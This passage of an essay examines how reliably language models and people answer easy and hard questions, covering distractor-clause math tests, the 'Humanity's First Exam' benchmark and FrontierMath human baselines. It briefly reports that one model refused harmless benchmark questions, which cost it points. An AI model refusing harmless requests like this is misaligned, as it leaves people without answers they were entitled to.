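Mirzadeh and colleagues got a less favourable result with two small models. They put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. A person who had seen eight such solutions would probably have learned to ignore irrelevant clauses, though nobody tested this either.

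### The replication of 2026

In March 2026, other researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They took 10 versions of each original template, which gave them 1,000 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released their set of irrelevant clauses, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new one for each question, with the three published examples as a guide. After dropping malformed questions, they had 945 left.

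On these questions the models' accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to classify the added clauses as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It classified only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) as irrelevant. On those 117, the models scored between 0 and 2 percentage points lower than without the clauses, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that models use the added facts when it is reasonable to do so, and that the test does not show a failure to reason.

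The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because the version tested was the same one that was current in 2024. It lost about 32 points in the original study and almost nothing on the filtered questions. Newer models cannot explain this difference, so it must come from the added clauses. This is good evidence against the idea that models calculate with any spare number in a question.

It is weaker evidence that the original errors were reasonable, because nobody outside the original team can check how many of the 2024 clauses were ambiguous. The new clauses produced a similar drop before filtering, which suggests that they were similar, but a different mixture of unclear questions and real mistakes could also produce a similar average.

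The filter may also have removed clauses that were fair but difficult. It kept a clause offering a 15% discount on orders of at least 50 anchors, in a problem about a smaller order, and one saying that some of the boys were siblings of some of the girls. It rejected a clause saying that some players' baskets had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could change the answer. But it also rejected one saying only that an item had been on sale at a different price last month. A careful reader has no reason to use last month's price, and a similar clause led o1-preview to a wrong answer in the problem about Liam.

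Using GPT-5.5 to remove ambiguous clauses risks circularity, because it may find a clause ambiguous for the same reason that other language models misuse it. If so, removing every clause that confuses GPT-5.5 will also remove most of those that confuse the other models, whether or not they would confuse a person.

A second audit, by Claude Opus 4.6, gives some reassurance. Opus accepted 36% of the clauses, or about 340, and the drops on this larger set were again indistinguishable from zero. However, Opus had written the clauses and was one of the models under test. The two auditors' agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.32, but their different acceptance rates explain much of this. If the kappa refers to the choice between keeping and rejecting a clause, auditors who accept 12% and 36% cannot reach more than about 0.40, even if the more lenient one accepts everything the other does. Opus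 seems mostly to have been more lenient than GPT-5.5, rather than to have judged ambiguity in a completely different way.

The number of questions also limits the conclusion. A score of 95% on 117 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points, and clustering by template could widen it. So the filtered results rule out a loss of 30 points, but not one of 3 or 4. A loss of 4 points would nearly double the error rate of a model that normally gets 5% wrong.

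Irrelevant facts can be closely related to a problem without making it ambiguous. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) complain in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* that earlier tests often used facts that were too easy to dismiss, such as the humidity in a pet shop when the question was about cats. In one of their problems, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and $5 for every half-hour of housecleaning, and yesterday did only 50 minutes of babysitting. The answer is clearly $10, even though the housecleaning rate looks relevant. Problems like this would be a better test than either the small kiwis or the sleeping cats.

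Having people solve the rejected questions could settle most of the dispute about the filter. If half of them used last month's price, the question would be unclear, and it would be unfair to count the same answer against a model. If nearly all of them ignored that price and the models used it, the models would be making a mistake that people avoid. Asking teachers only to label the clauses would be less useful, because people are often wrong about what other people will do, as Webson and colleagues showed when they tested such an assumption.

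### An economics exam without students

Irrelevant text still had a large effect on harder problems in the summer of 2026. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics, each with one correct answer. Every problem had a control version and a version with a red herring, which was typically 37 words long and looked relevant but was not needed. The models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without, which produced 45,402 scored answers.

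The models got 58.7% of the control versions right and about 46% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence, an estimated loss of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.6, clustered by problem). Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with the added sentence, and the other improved by 0.2 points. Models that reason before answering were more accurate overall but lost about as much accuracy as the others. They fell from 66.5% to 55.1%, while the others fell from 44.3% to 30.4%.

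The red herrings in this study did less harm than the three sentences in the cat study if measured by the ratio of error rates, but more if measured by the difference. The red herrings raised the error rate from about 41% to 54%, which is 1.3 times as high and amounts to 12 extra errors per hundred answers. The sentences in the cat study tripled the error rate but added only three errors per hundred. The difference matters more to someone who relies on the answers.

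The wrong answers were also hard to recognise. A second model judged that the final answer followed from the reasoning shown in 85.9% of responses to the control problems and 84.6% of responses to problems with a red herring. A reader who checked only whether the reasoning supported the answer would have noticed almost no difference. The reader would have had to solve the problem independently or know the answer to catch the extra errors.

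The study describes models "taking a graduate economics exam" but reports no results for students on either version, so it can't show whether the models were more easily misled than the people for whom such exams are written. Akimitsu shares the problems with researchers on request but withholds them from the public to keep them out of training data. Ordinary readers therefore can't judge whether an added sentence was irrelevant or whether, like the donated muffins, it changed the question's apparent meaning. The replication of the kiwi test shows that results can depend heavily on this difference.

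Testing students would be feasible but expensive. Each student should see only one version of any problem, with a red herring in half of the problems. With accuracy near 50%, 300 answers would give a standard error of almost 6 points for the difference between the two halves, even if the answers were independent, so a real loss of 12 points could easily go undetected. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 1,100 answers, or 110 students solving ten graduate-level problems each. If the students also lost about 12 points, the red herrings would be either confusing or simply difficult for everyone. If the students lost only 2 or 3, the models would have a weakness that the students largely lack.

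## Humanity's First Exam

The puzzles described earlier gave mixed evidence on whether people and language models find the same questions hard. If they did, people could trust a model with anything they find easy themselves and check only the rest. Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, tests this with questions that most people answer correctly in a minute or two. Each began as a question that some model had got wrong.

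### Long sums and short ones

In an earlier study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a level of difficulty below which models make no mistakes. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, including addition. For addition, they generated 3,142 sums of numbers with up to 100 digits and gave each one to the models in 15 wordings. Their opening example is a model that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fails at "Add 3913 and 92". The same model may succeed if the user types "3913 + 92 =" instead.

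The researchers asked volunteers recruited online how hard they expected each sum to be for people. The number of carries matched these expectations better than other measures, such as those based on the number of digits. The researchers then converted the number of carries into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of average people expected to fail.

The scores are too high to be human error rates. The sum 24,427 + 7,120 has one carry and scores 35, while published examples with three and nine carries score 65 and 98.7. All three lie on the same curve, which gives about 50 for 3,913 + 92, a sum with two carries. Surely fewer than half of all adults would get this sum wrong with a pencil and some time. In the phone game, the predicted error rate for 7 + 8 was below 6% even under time pressure. Length also has no effect on the score, so adding two 50-digit numbers without carrying is rated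 no harder than 2 + 3. The scale is better suited to ranking sums than to estimating how often people fail, and Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues themselves advise caution with its values.

The difficulty score's ranking of the questions predicted the models' results fairly well. Accuracy fell as the score rose, and the correlation was high for every family and task except BLOOM on addition. But no family had a range of easy questions that it answered reliably. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy questions. Failures on the easiest items were more evident in tasks such as unscrambling words and naming cities than in addition.

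A second group of participants checked the models' outputs and marked each as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers. Users could reasonably rely on checking only for easy sums and a wider range of word puzzles, where checking is simple and participants accepted few wrong answers. The news site Futurism reports that participants misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time. That range seems to include right answers they rejected, so it is not quite the share of wrong answers they accepted. Its upper end is similar to the 40% of errors that Panko's spreadsheet inspectors missed.

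Newer models also gave more wrong answers that people had to catch. Early models often produced text that did not answer the question, which nobody would mistake for a solution. GPT-4 almost always gave an answer, and its wrong answers usually looked plausible.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. Unlike some later models, none of them reasons at length before answering, which made a big difference to GPT-5's long multiplications. The study is therefore poor evidence about which sums current models get wrong, but it showed that a model can do the hard version of a task and still fail the easy one.

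### Questions that a model had failed

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, began with chatbot blunders that had spread on social media. They sorted these and other examples into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects in a picture or putting a list in order, and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be simple to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd.

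The researchers also gave each question four times to each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This is a low bar, because a question that every model got wrong only 3.4% of the time would still have had an even chance of being kept. The exam can therefore contain both questions that some model nearly always gets wrong and questions that a model got wrong once by chance.

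The 321 questions that passed became "seeds". For each seed, the researchers wrote four variants, changing names, the order of clauses or the look of a picture while keeping the task and its difficulty the same. Each variant also had to produce at least one failure, this time among 28 answers from seven models. The researchers dropped six seeds because they could not find four such variants, which left 315 families of five prompts.

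The researchers then removed 64 families because fewer than three of four people had solved the seed. They removed another 115 after an audit found ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Finally, they dropped one variant from each remaining family. The finished exam has 136 families of four prompts, or 544 in all, and more than half of the prompts include an image.

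Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that an error rate on these questions is not an error rate on simple questions in general. The selection favored the kinds of question on which earlier models were weak. However, 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the questions were not selected for those models' own chance errors. GPT-5.5, which was used to help select the questions, got 84.5% of the final prompts right on a single try, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8%.

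### Sixteen correct answers in a row

Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools. The main score, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers each of the four prompts in a family correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in total. It extends pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs are correct, from one question to a group of similar ones.

With six runs per prompt, the researchers estimate pass^4 by asking how many of the possible ways to pick four runs contain no error. If *c* of the six runs are correct, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, then

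pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

This equals 1 if all six runs are correct, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. The score for the family is the product over its four prompts:

family pass^4 = pass^4(prompt 1) × pass^4(prompt 2) × pass^4(prompt 3) × pass^4(prompt 4)

The score is very sensitive to single errors. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 runs right has 96% accuracy but a family pass^4 of only 1/3, because four runs drawn from the six on the prompt with the error will include the wrong run two times out of three. If two prompts have one error each, the score falls to 1/9.

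| Model | Correct on a single try | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (12th) | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (18th) | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models get 96% to 98% right on a single try and average 85.8% on family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second. Part of the gap is due to its refusals to answer harmless questions, which count as failures. If these refusals counted as correct, its family pass^4 would rise by 4.4 points.

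For the top five models, the chance of at least one correct answer among the 16 is 100%. A model that always solved three of the prompts and never solved the fourth would also score 100%, so Kelly and colleagues are too generous when they conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability and mostly fail to use it consistently. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed in all six runs. Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are of this kind. Its accuracy rises only from 97.8% to 97.9% when it gets four tries, so most of its wrong answers must come from about 11 prompts that it failed every time.

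These repeated failures differ from students' systematic mistakes, though. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger would fail all four versions of a subtraction problem that needs borrowing. For each of the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one prompt, and the model solved the other three in all six runs. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three prompts combined.

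A prompt like that might contain a difficulty that the other prompts in its family lack, or its reference answer might be wrong. The researchers audited this family and found no fault, but no one in the human baseline saw the variant.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the models' answers against the reference. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. It reviewed only those answers, so it could not find wrong answers that the grader had marked correct.

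### The mathematical questions

Forty of the 136 families fall under "Math & Algorithmic", but most are not mathematics in the usual sense. The largest group, with 13 families, tests following strict instructions on wording or format. Others involve reversing or editing strings of characters, sorting lists, and manipulating symbols by rule. Only three families test arithmetic, and another five test ideas such as magnitude and units. Together, these eight families contain 32 prompts.

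The table shows family pass^4 for each group. The last column is for GPT-6.2 Astra with reasoning set to low, which cut its average reasoning length from 204 tokens to 14.

| Group | Families | Average of top five | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math & Algorithmic | 40 | 96.4% | 98.3% | 57.2% |
| Reasoning & Language | 18 | 85.7% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Spatial & Positional | 27 | 83.8% | 90.1% | 72.3% |
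| Vision | 51 | 78.6% | 90.2% | 83.7% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 98.3% on the mathematical group corresponds to one wrong answer out of 960, on questions chosen because earlier models had failed them. One error in six on one prompt reduces that family's score to 1/3, which lowers the group score by 1.7 points because there are 40 families. Any second error would have lowered it further. The 97.5% of Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon is equivalent to scoring zero on one family, which can happen when a model consistently fails just one of that family's prompts.

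Smaller, cheaper models do much worse. GPT-6 Luna scores 30.0% on the mathematical group and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scores 46.5%. Some of their errors are slips in the strict sense. The smallest models made nearly all of the 132 errors in carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote down a different one.

With little reasoning, even the best model loses 41 points on the mathematical questions but only 6.5 on vision. Gemini 4 Carbon similarly loses 42 points on the mathematical questions and 3 on vision. Written reasoning helps a model keep track of letters and digits, but not much when it has misread the picture. On the mathematical questions, the researchers' main results compare models given plenty of reasoning with people given paper, which is roughly fair.

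### Four people and one attempt

Four people answered each of the 315 seeds. They worked at their own pace with pen and paper or a plain text window. They could not use calculators, search, code, language models or word counters, and they could not copy and paste. Nobody answered a question that they had written or reviewed, which suggests that some may have worked on other parts of the exam. The description includes little else about who they were, so it is hard to know which population they represent.

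The four people got 80.3% of their 1,260 answers right, with a median time of 1.5 minutes per question. All four were right on about half of the seeds. On the 136 seeds that made it into the exam, they got 494 of 544 answers right, or 90.8% (the exam also has 544 prompts, by coincidence).

The second figure is partly a result of the filter. A question stayed in only if at least three of the four people had solved it, so accuracy on the remaining questions could not have been below 75%. The researchers used the same answers to choose the questions and to score the people, and some questions passed because those four people happened to do well. If all 315 seeds had been equally hard, with an 80.3% chance of a correct answer on each, keeping only those with three or four correct answers would have raised the average to 87.6% by luck alone.

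The seeds differed in difficulty, so the filter also removed some that really were harder. A simple model of those differences (a beta distribution fitted to the numbers of seeds solved by four, three or fewer people) predicts that four new people would get about 85% of the kept questions right. The later audit for ambiguity made no visible difference to the human score. Accuracy was already 90.8% on the 251 seeds that passed the human filter, before the audit removed 115 of them.

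A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the person rather than the question. For example, three of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence, and three of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. Yet the audit later discarded nearly half of the families that people had found easy enough. The audit also covered the variants and the automatic grading, so this does not contradict the reviewer's finding, but it makes it a little harder to believe that faulty questions caused only four of the human errors.

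### Why there is no human family pass^4

The people answered each seed once and never saw the variants. Their 90.8% is therefore comparable with a model's accuracy on a single try, and there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

If a person has a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right and the answers are independent, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row is 0.908¹⁶, or about 21%. Under those assumptions, the top models would be about four times as reliable as people.

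The calculation can be checked for models, and it is inaccurate for them. Claude Opus 5.5 has a single-try accuracy of 91.2%, almost the same as the human figure. If its answers were independent, all sixteen would be correct 23% of the time, but its actual family pass^4 is 63.0% because its errors cluster on certain prompts.

People's errors surely cluster too, although nobody has measured how much. If each person either always or never solved a family, the human score would be 90.8%, the same as for a single try. It would be 21% if every question were equally hard for everyone and errors were independent. Any figure between the two would fit the data. Both limits depend on the variants being as hard for people as the seeds and on 90.8% being the right starting point. Starting from the 85% predicted for new people would reduce the lower limit to about 7%.

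People also change during a test. Someone who lists the colours of letters in four similar pictures, four times each, may improve with practice or stop paying attention. They would also remember their earlier answers, as in any retest.

Part of the gap would be easy to close. The four prompts in a family have their own wording and pictures, so a person could answer each one once without just repeating a remembered answer. At a minute per prompt, one person could answer all 544 in about nine hours. The share of families in which the person answered all four prompts correctly could then be compared with a model's share from one run per prompt. The test would also show whether people can solve the variant that 15 models failed to solve.

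### An order of difficulty turned upside down

People were least accurate on the mathematical questions, at 76%, and on reasoning and language, at 77%. They did best on vision, at 84%. The order was reversed for the 18 models, which scored 98% on the mathematical seeds and 83% on vision. Across 19 of the narrower skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 an exact reversal. Logical deduction was the hardest skill for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest skills for people and the hardest for models.

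The human percentages cover all 315 candidate seeds, including those that people found too hard, while the models' percentages cover only the 136 that remained. Kelly and colleagues therefore warn that only the order of the categories can be compared, not the percentages themselves. They add that the five models used to select the questions showed the same order on all 315 seeds as the later models did on the 136, so the difference in questions probably did not cause the reversal.

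The way the questions were written might have created some of this negative correlation, because every question had to make a model fail. A plain picture of some coffee mugs might be enough in a skill where models are weak, but where they are strong, an author would have to write something fiddly, which would be hard for people too. People would then do worst in the areas where models are best, even if ordinary questions in those areas were easy for both. The correlation is also uncertain because it rests on only 19 skills, with a range of roughly −0.85 to −0.25.

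Other studies find that, within a single kind of task, problems that are harder for people also tend to be harder for models. *RIDE* (2025) compares the accuracy of 35 models on 2,000 competition problems with the problems' difficulty ratings for human contestants. Accuracy tended to fall as the rating rose, with a correlation of −0.52, where −1 would mean complete agreement. *The Shared Word* (2026) finds that models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that no human judgment got right, and the researchers could not identify a single reason.

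Agreement between human and model difficulty is weaker on tests that mix many subjects. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates how hard each question is for models from which models solve it, and compares these estimates with several human measures of difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that spans many academic fields, most correlations were absent or negative. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they were positive but weak.

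This fits the addition study, where sums with more carrying were harder for both models and people. A person can probably guess which of two sums a model is more likely to get wrong. Guessing whether it will do worse on a sum or on a photograph of keys is much harder, because the human sense of difficulty either helps little or misleads people when they compare such different tasks.

Within the final exam, human agreement did not predict the models' results. Models averaged 89% on seeds that all four people had solved and 93% on seeds that three had solved. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the filter had already removed the questions that people found hard, and the remaining groups differ by only one person's answer, which could easily be a slip.

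### What "easy for people" means here

The researchers describe the exam as a set of elementary tasks on which perfect consistency is expected. People do not meet that standard either. They got about one in 11 answers wrong, even though the questions had been filtered in their favour. The exam counts a question as "easy" if at least three of four people answered it correctly on one attempt, without help and without hurrying, so a careful adult may still get some wrong.

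On a single try, 12 of the 18 models scored above the human 90.8%. This is more impressive because each question was included only if a model had got it wrong and at least three of the four people had got it right. If "as reliable as a human" refers to the share of correct answers, the leading models already are, even on questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong. Their lead is probably largest on the mathematical questions. On vision questions, the average model may still be behind people, because its 83% is about what people scored before the questions they found hardest were removed.

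Similar caution applies to the finding that at least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86 seeds that all four people solved. The models had more chances to fail, because each seed received 108 answers from the 18 models and only four from people. If 108 people answer a question that 99% of people get right, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them gets it wrong.

The exam is more useful as a test of whether a model can work unattended. A company that uses a model to read thousands of labels or invoices needs to know how often it will fail on a simple item and whether it will fail on that item again. Family pass^4 is directly relevant to both questions, and would be even if people scored worse. But a company deciding whether to replace a clerk would also need the clerk's error rate on the same labels.

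Asking a model which questions people find easy would not be a good substitute for testing people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that larger models tend to give similar estimates of how difficult exam questions are, but that these estimates differ from the difficulty students actually experience. The researchers behind the exam were right to pay for human answers, even if they paid for only one attempt from each person.

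Those answers could also be used to build a test that selects for human errors. The 64 families that the human filter removed contain seeds that at least two of four people got wrong, such as the one about the treaty. Removing the ambiguous ones and adding new questions chosen because someone had failed them would produce an exam on which people looked unreliable and many models might look excellent. A fair comparison would have to draw its questions from the work itself, without selecting them by who gets them wrong.

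## Competition problems and the human teams on FrontierMath

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI gave the same questions to a language model and to teams of mathematicians and students. The questions came from FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of several hundred mostly unpublished problems, which range from undergraduate to research level and have answers that a program can check. The model did better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined.

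### Eight teams and 23 questions

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a test of about forty people in eight teams of four or five. Participants needed evidence of exceptional mathematical ability, such as a PhD or a very strong record in student competitions. Most teams were roughly half undergraduates and half subject experts. The teams had 4.5 hours and could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team.

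Seven of the 23 questions were "general" ones that a good undergraduate could attempt. Epoch dropped an eighth because a contestant had written it. The other 16 were research-level questions in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch chose these subjects to suit the participating experts, but no team had an expert in all four.

The model was OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting, which Epoch describes as the best system on FrontierMath at the time.

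| | Questions solved | Share of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual range for a team | 3 to 6 | 13% to 26% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Solved by at least one team | 8 | 35% |

The model answered about 0.6 more questions correctly than the average team. With only 23 questions, the standard error of its score is nearly 9 percentage points, and Epoch describes the two as roughly on par.

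### The average team and the combined teams

The teams gave about 35 correct answers to only eight different questions. If every question had been equally hard and the teams had succeeded independently, the teams between them would have solved 81% of the questions (1 − 0.81⁸) instead of 35%. The teams mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, as repeated runs of a model do.

The average team score corresponds to a model's pass@1, its chance of success on a single attempt. Epoch gave o4-mini one attempt per question, so for someone choosing between one team and one run, the relevant comparison is o4-mini's 22% against the average team's 19%.

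The human teams' 35% is closer to a pass@8 score, because it counts a question as solved if any of the eight teams solved it. Comparing it with o4-mini's 22% gives the human teams seven extra attempts. Eight runs of o4-mini would be a better match, though they would resemble one team trying eight times with no memory of earlier attempts. Eight different models would be more like eight different teams, but perhaps only slightly, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved exactly the same five questions as o4-mini and combining the two would not have raised the score.

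A combined score also requires a way to tell which answer is right. If eight teams submit eight different numbers, a client without the answer key still has to choose one. Each team had four or five people, who could divide up the questions and check each other's work, so an individual mathematician would probably have scored lower than the 19%.

Epoch argues that the average team score understates human ability, because the teams lacked experts in some subjects, and that the combined score overstates it. It estimates human performance in the contest at 20% to 30%. For FrontierMath as a whole, Epoch suggests 30% to 50%, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. The hardest of the three tiers supplied 70% of the contest questions but only 40% of the full benchmark. Reweighting the results raised the average team score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%.

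The same adjustment predicts that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, roughly twice its actual score of 19%. If the adjustment inflated the human figures by the same factor, the corrected figures would be about 15% and 27%. Epoch says it is not sure the method is any good.

A later test shows how much the choice of statistic can affect a single model's score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two tests of GPT-5 Pro on 48 research-level problems, one through the ordinary web app and one with Epoch's own software. The model solved six problems each time and eight in total, so it must have solved four both times. Its score is 13% averaged over the two attempts, 17% if one success is enough, and 8% if both must succeed.

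### Time, tools and prize money

Each team had less than 12 minutes per question if everyone worked on one question at a time, or about 50 minutes of one person's time per question if the members split up. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. o4-mini needed 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch considers it very possible that the teams would have done much better with more than an afternoon to work.

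The scoring rules may also have lowered the human result. Teams earned one point for a general question and two for an advanced one, plus an extra point for each of the five subject areas in which they answered a question correctly. The first correct answer in topology was therefore worth three points, compared with one for a second general question. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400. These incentives gave teams, but not the model, a reason to abandon an easy question and try a hard one, which could lower the 19% because it is based on questions answered correctly rather than points.

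The tools allowed also differ between tests. In Epoch's usual setup, a model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem, but it cannot search the internet as the teams could. Epoch has allowed web search in some other tests, and it considers searching legitimate because the problems are not public and its rules allow looking up papers. Searching can make a real difference. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work.

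The same model can get different scores from different testers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why OpenAI's results for its own models differed from Epoch's. OpenAI may have used better supporting software, let the models compute for longer, or tested them on a different selection of problems. A human baseline can't match all of these setups, so it would have to match one of them.

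### FrontierMath in 2026

After the contest, Epoch predicted that models would clearly outperform the human teams by the end of 2025. By September 2026, models had solved nearly all the problems in Tier 4, an additional set harder than anything in the contest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score on the revised Tier 4 as 97.6%, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) writes that GPT-6 Astra also solved the last remaining problem in the set that no model had solved.

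The revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, so a score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private ones. One failure in 41 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 13% on similar problems. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any reasoning setting, which gives a model several chances at a lucky run. Even so, GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly have beaten all eight teams combined, given the same tools.

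OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, and before the revision it had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. This access could have given OpenAI's models an unfair advantage, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those it had not. Epoch found that the difference was not statistically significant, and cheating would have produced a difference in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in total, so it missed at most one of those that Epoch kept to itself.

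### When the answer key is wrong

Between the contest and GPT-6 Astra's result, Epoch discovered that a large share of FrontierMath was faulty. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, Epoch estimated when it released the benchmark that 7% of the problems had fatal ambiguities, wrong answers or errors in the program that checks answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version of June 2026 dealt with errors in 42%.

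| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all of these problems. In the commentary *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, abvx writes, without citing evidence, that many of the errors were lost signs, off-by-one answers, and mistakes in copying a correct solution into the checking code. If that is right, many of the errors were slips by people who knew the mathematics.

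The 42% of FrontierMath problems that are faulty is not comparable to a model's share of wrong answers. Each problem consists of a question, a long solution and a piece of code, and an error in any of them makes the problem faulty. A small error rate per step could easily make 42% of the problems faulty, just as a small error rate per cell leaves nearly every large spreadsheet with at least one error.

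A wrong key lowers the measured accuracy of everyone who takes the test, but it costs strong solvers more. Suppose that a share *e* of the answers in the key are wrong, that a solver's true accuracy is *a*, and that the solver matches a wrong key with probability *m*. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

For problems with long numerical answers, *m* is close to zero unless the solver makes the same mistake as the problem's author. If a third of the answer key is wrong, a solver with a true accuracy of 90% scores 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 30% scores 20%. The first solver's measured error rate rises from 10% to 40%, while the second's rises only from 70% to 80%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 40.

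If a third of a test's official answers are wrong, nobody can score more than 67%, and this ceiling can look like a limit of the solver. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath, however often they tried. It believed then that few of the problems were faulty. If about a third of the answers were wrong, people couldn't have scored on much of the remaining 30% either.

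Faulty questions would probably have made less difference to the contest, because both sides had low scores. If a third of the 23 questions had wrong answer keys, the average team would have solved about 28% of the sound ones and o4-mini about 33%, so o4-mini would still be ahead. But the faults might not affect both sides equally. If every team had answered one of the faulty questions correctly and o4-mini had missed it, correcting the key would give the average team one more correct answer and put it in the lead.

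### Putnam competitors and six models

FrontierMath's human results come from forty people on one afternoon, whereas the Putnam competition, an annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, has decades of results. Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) collected 360 Putnam problems, along with competitors' scores, and gave the same problems to six models. Their paper, *How Hard is Math?*, is from a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

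All the problems had difficulty ratings of 7, 8 or 9 on a ten-point scale devised by competition experts. Competitors' scores followed the ratings closely, with a correlation of magnitude 0.80, but the models' accuracy stayed about the same at all three levels. Other signs of difficulty, such as the length of a model's solution and its lowest confidence in any word, also had correlations below 0.10 with the ratings. On two sets of competition problems with a wider range of difficulty, the strongest of these correlations were about 0.35 to 0.40.

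These results suggest that an experienced coach could predict which Putnam problems students will miss, but not which ones these models will miss. Difficulty may affect the accuracy of other models, since five of the six tested were small models that researchers can run on their own computers and the sixth was GPT-4o mini. If a model fails most of the easier Putnam problems, its accuracy cannot be much lower on the harder ones.

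The two correlations also measure different things. A competitor score for a problem presumably averages over many people, whereas each model gave one right-or-wrong answer. Suppose a model solved 30% of the problems at level 7, 20% at level 8 and 10% at level 9, with equal numbers of problems at each level. Despite this steep decline, the correlation between the rating and whether each answer was right would be only about −0.20. *RIDE*, described earlier, found a stronger correlation, but it could average over 35 models.

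Marking errors would weaken the relationship further. Another language model marked the answers, and it agrees with human graders 86% of the time. If it were as likely to mark a right answer wrong as a wrong answer right, a true decline from 30% to 10% would appear as one from 36% to 21%.

Time limits, which the models did not have, may have made the human correlation stronger than difficulty alone would. Putnam competitors get three hours for six problems, and the harder ones usually come later in each session. Someone who spends two hours on the first three problems will do badly on the last one even if they could have solved it with more time.

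### Six students and a team leader

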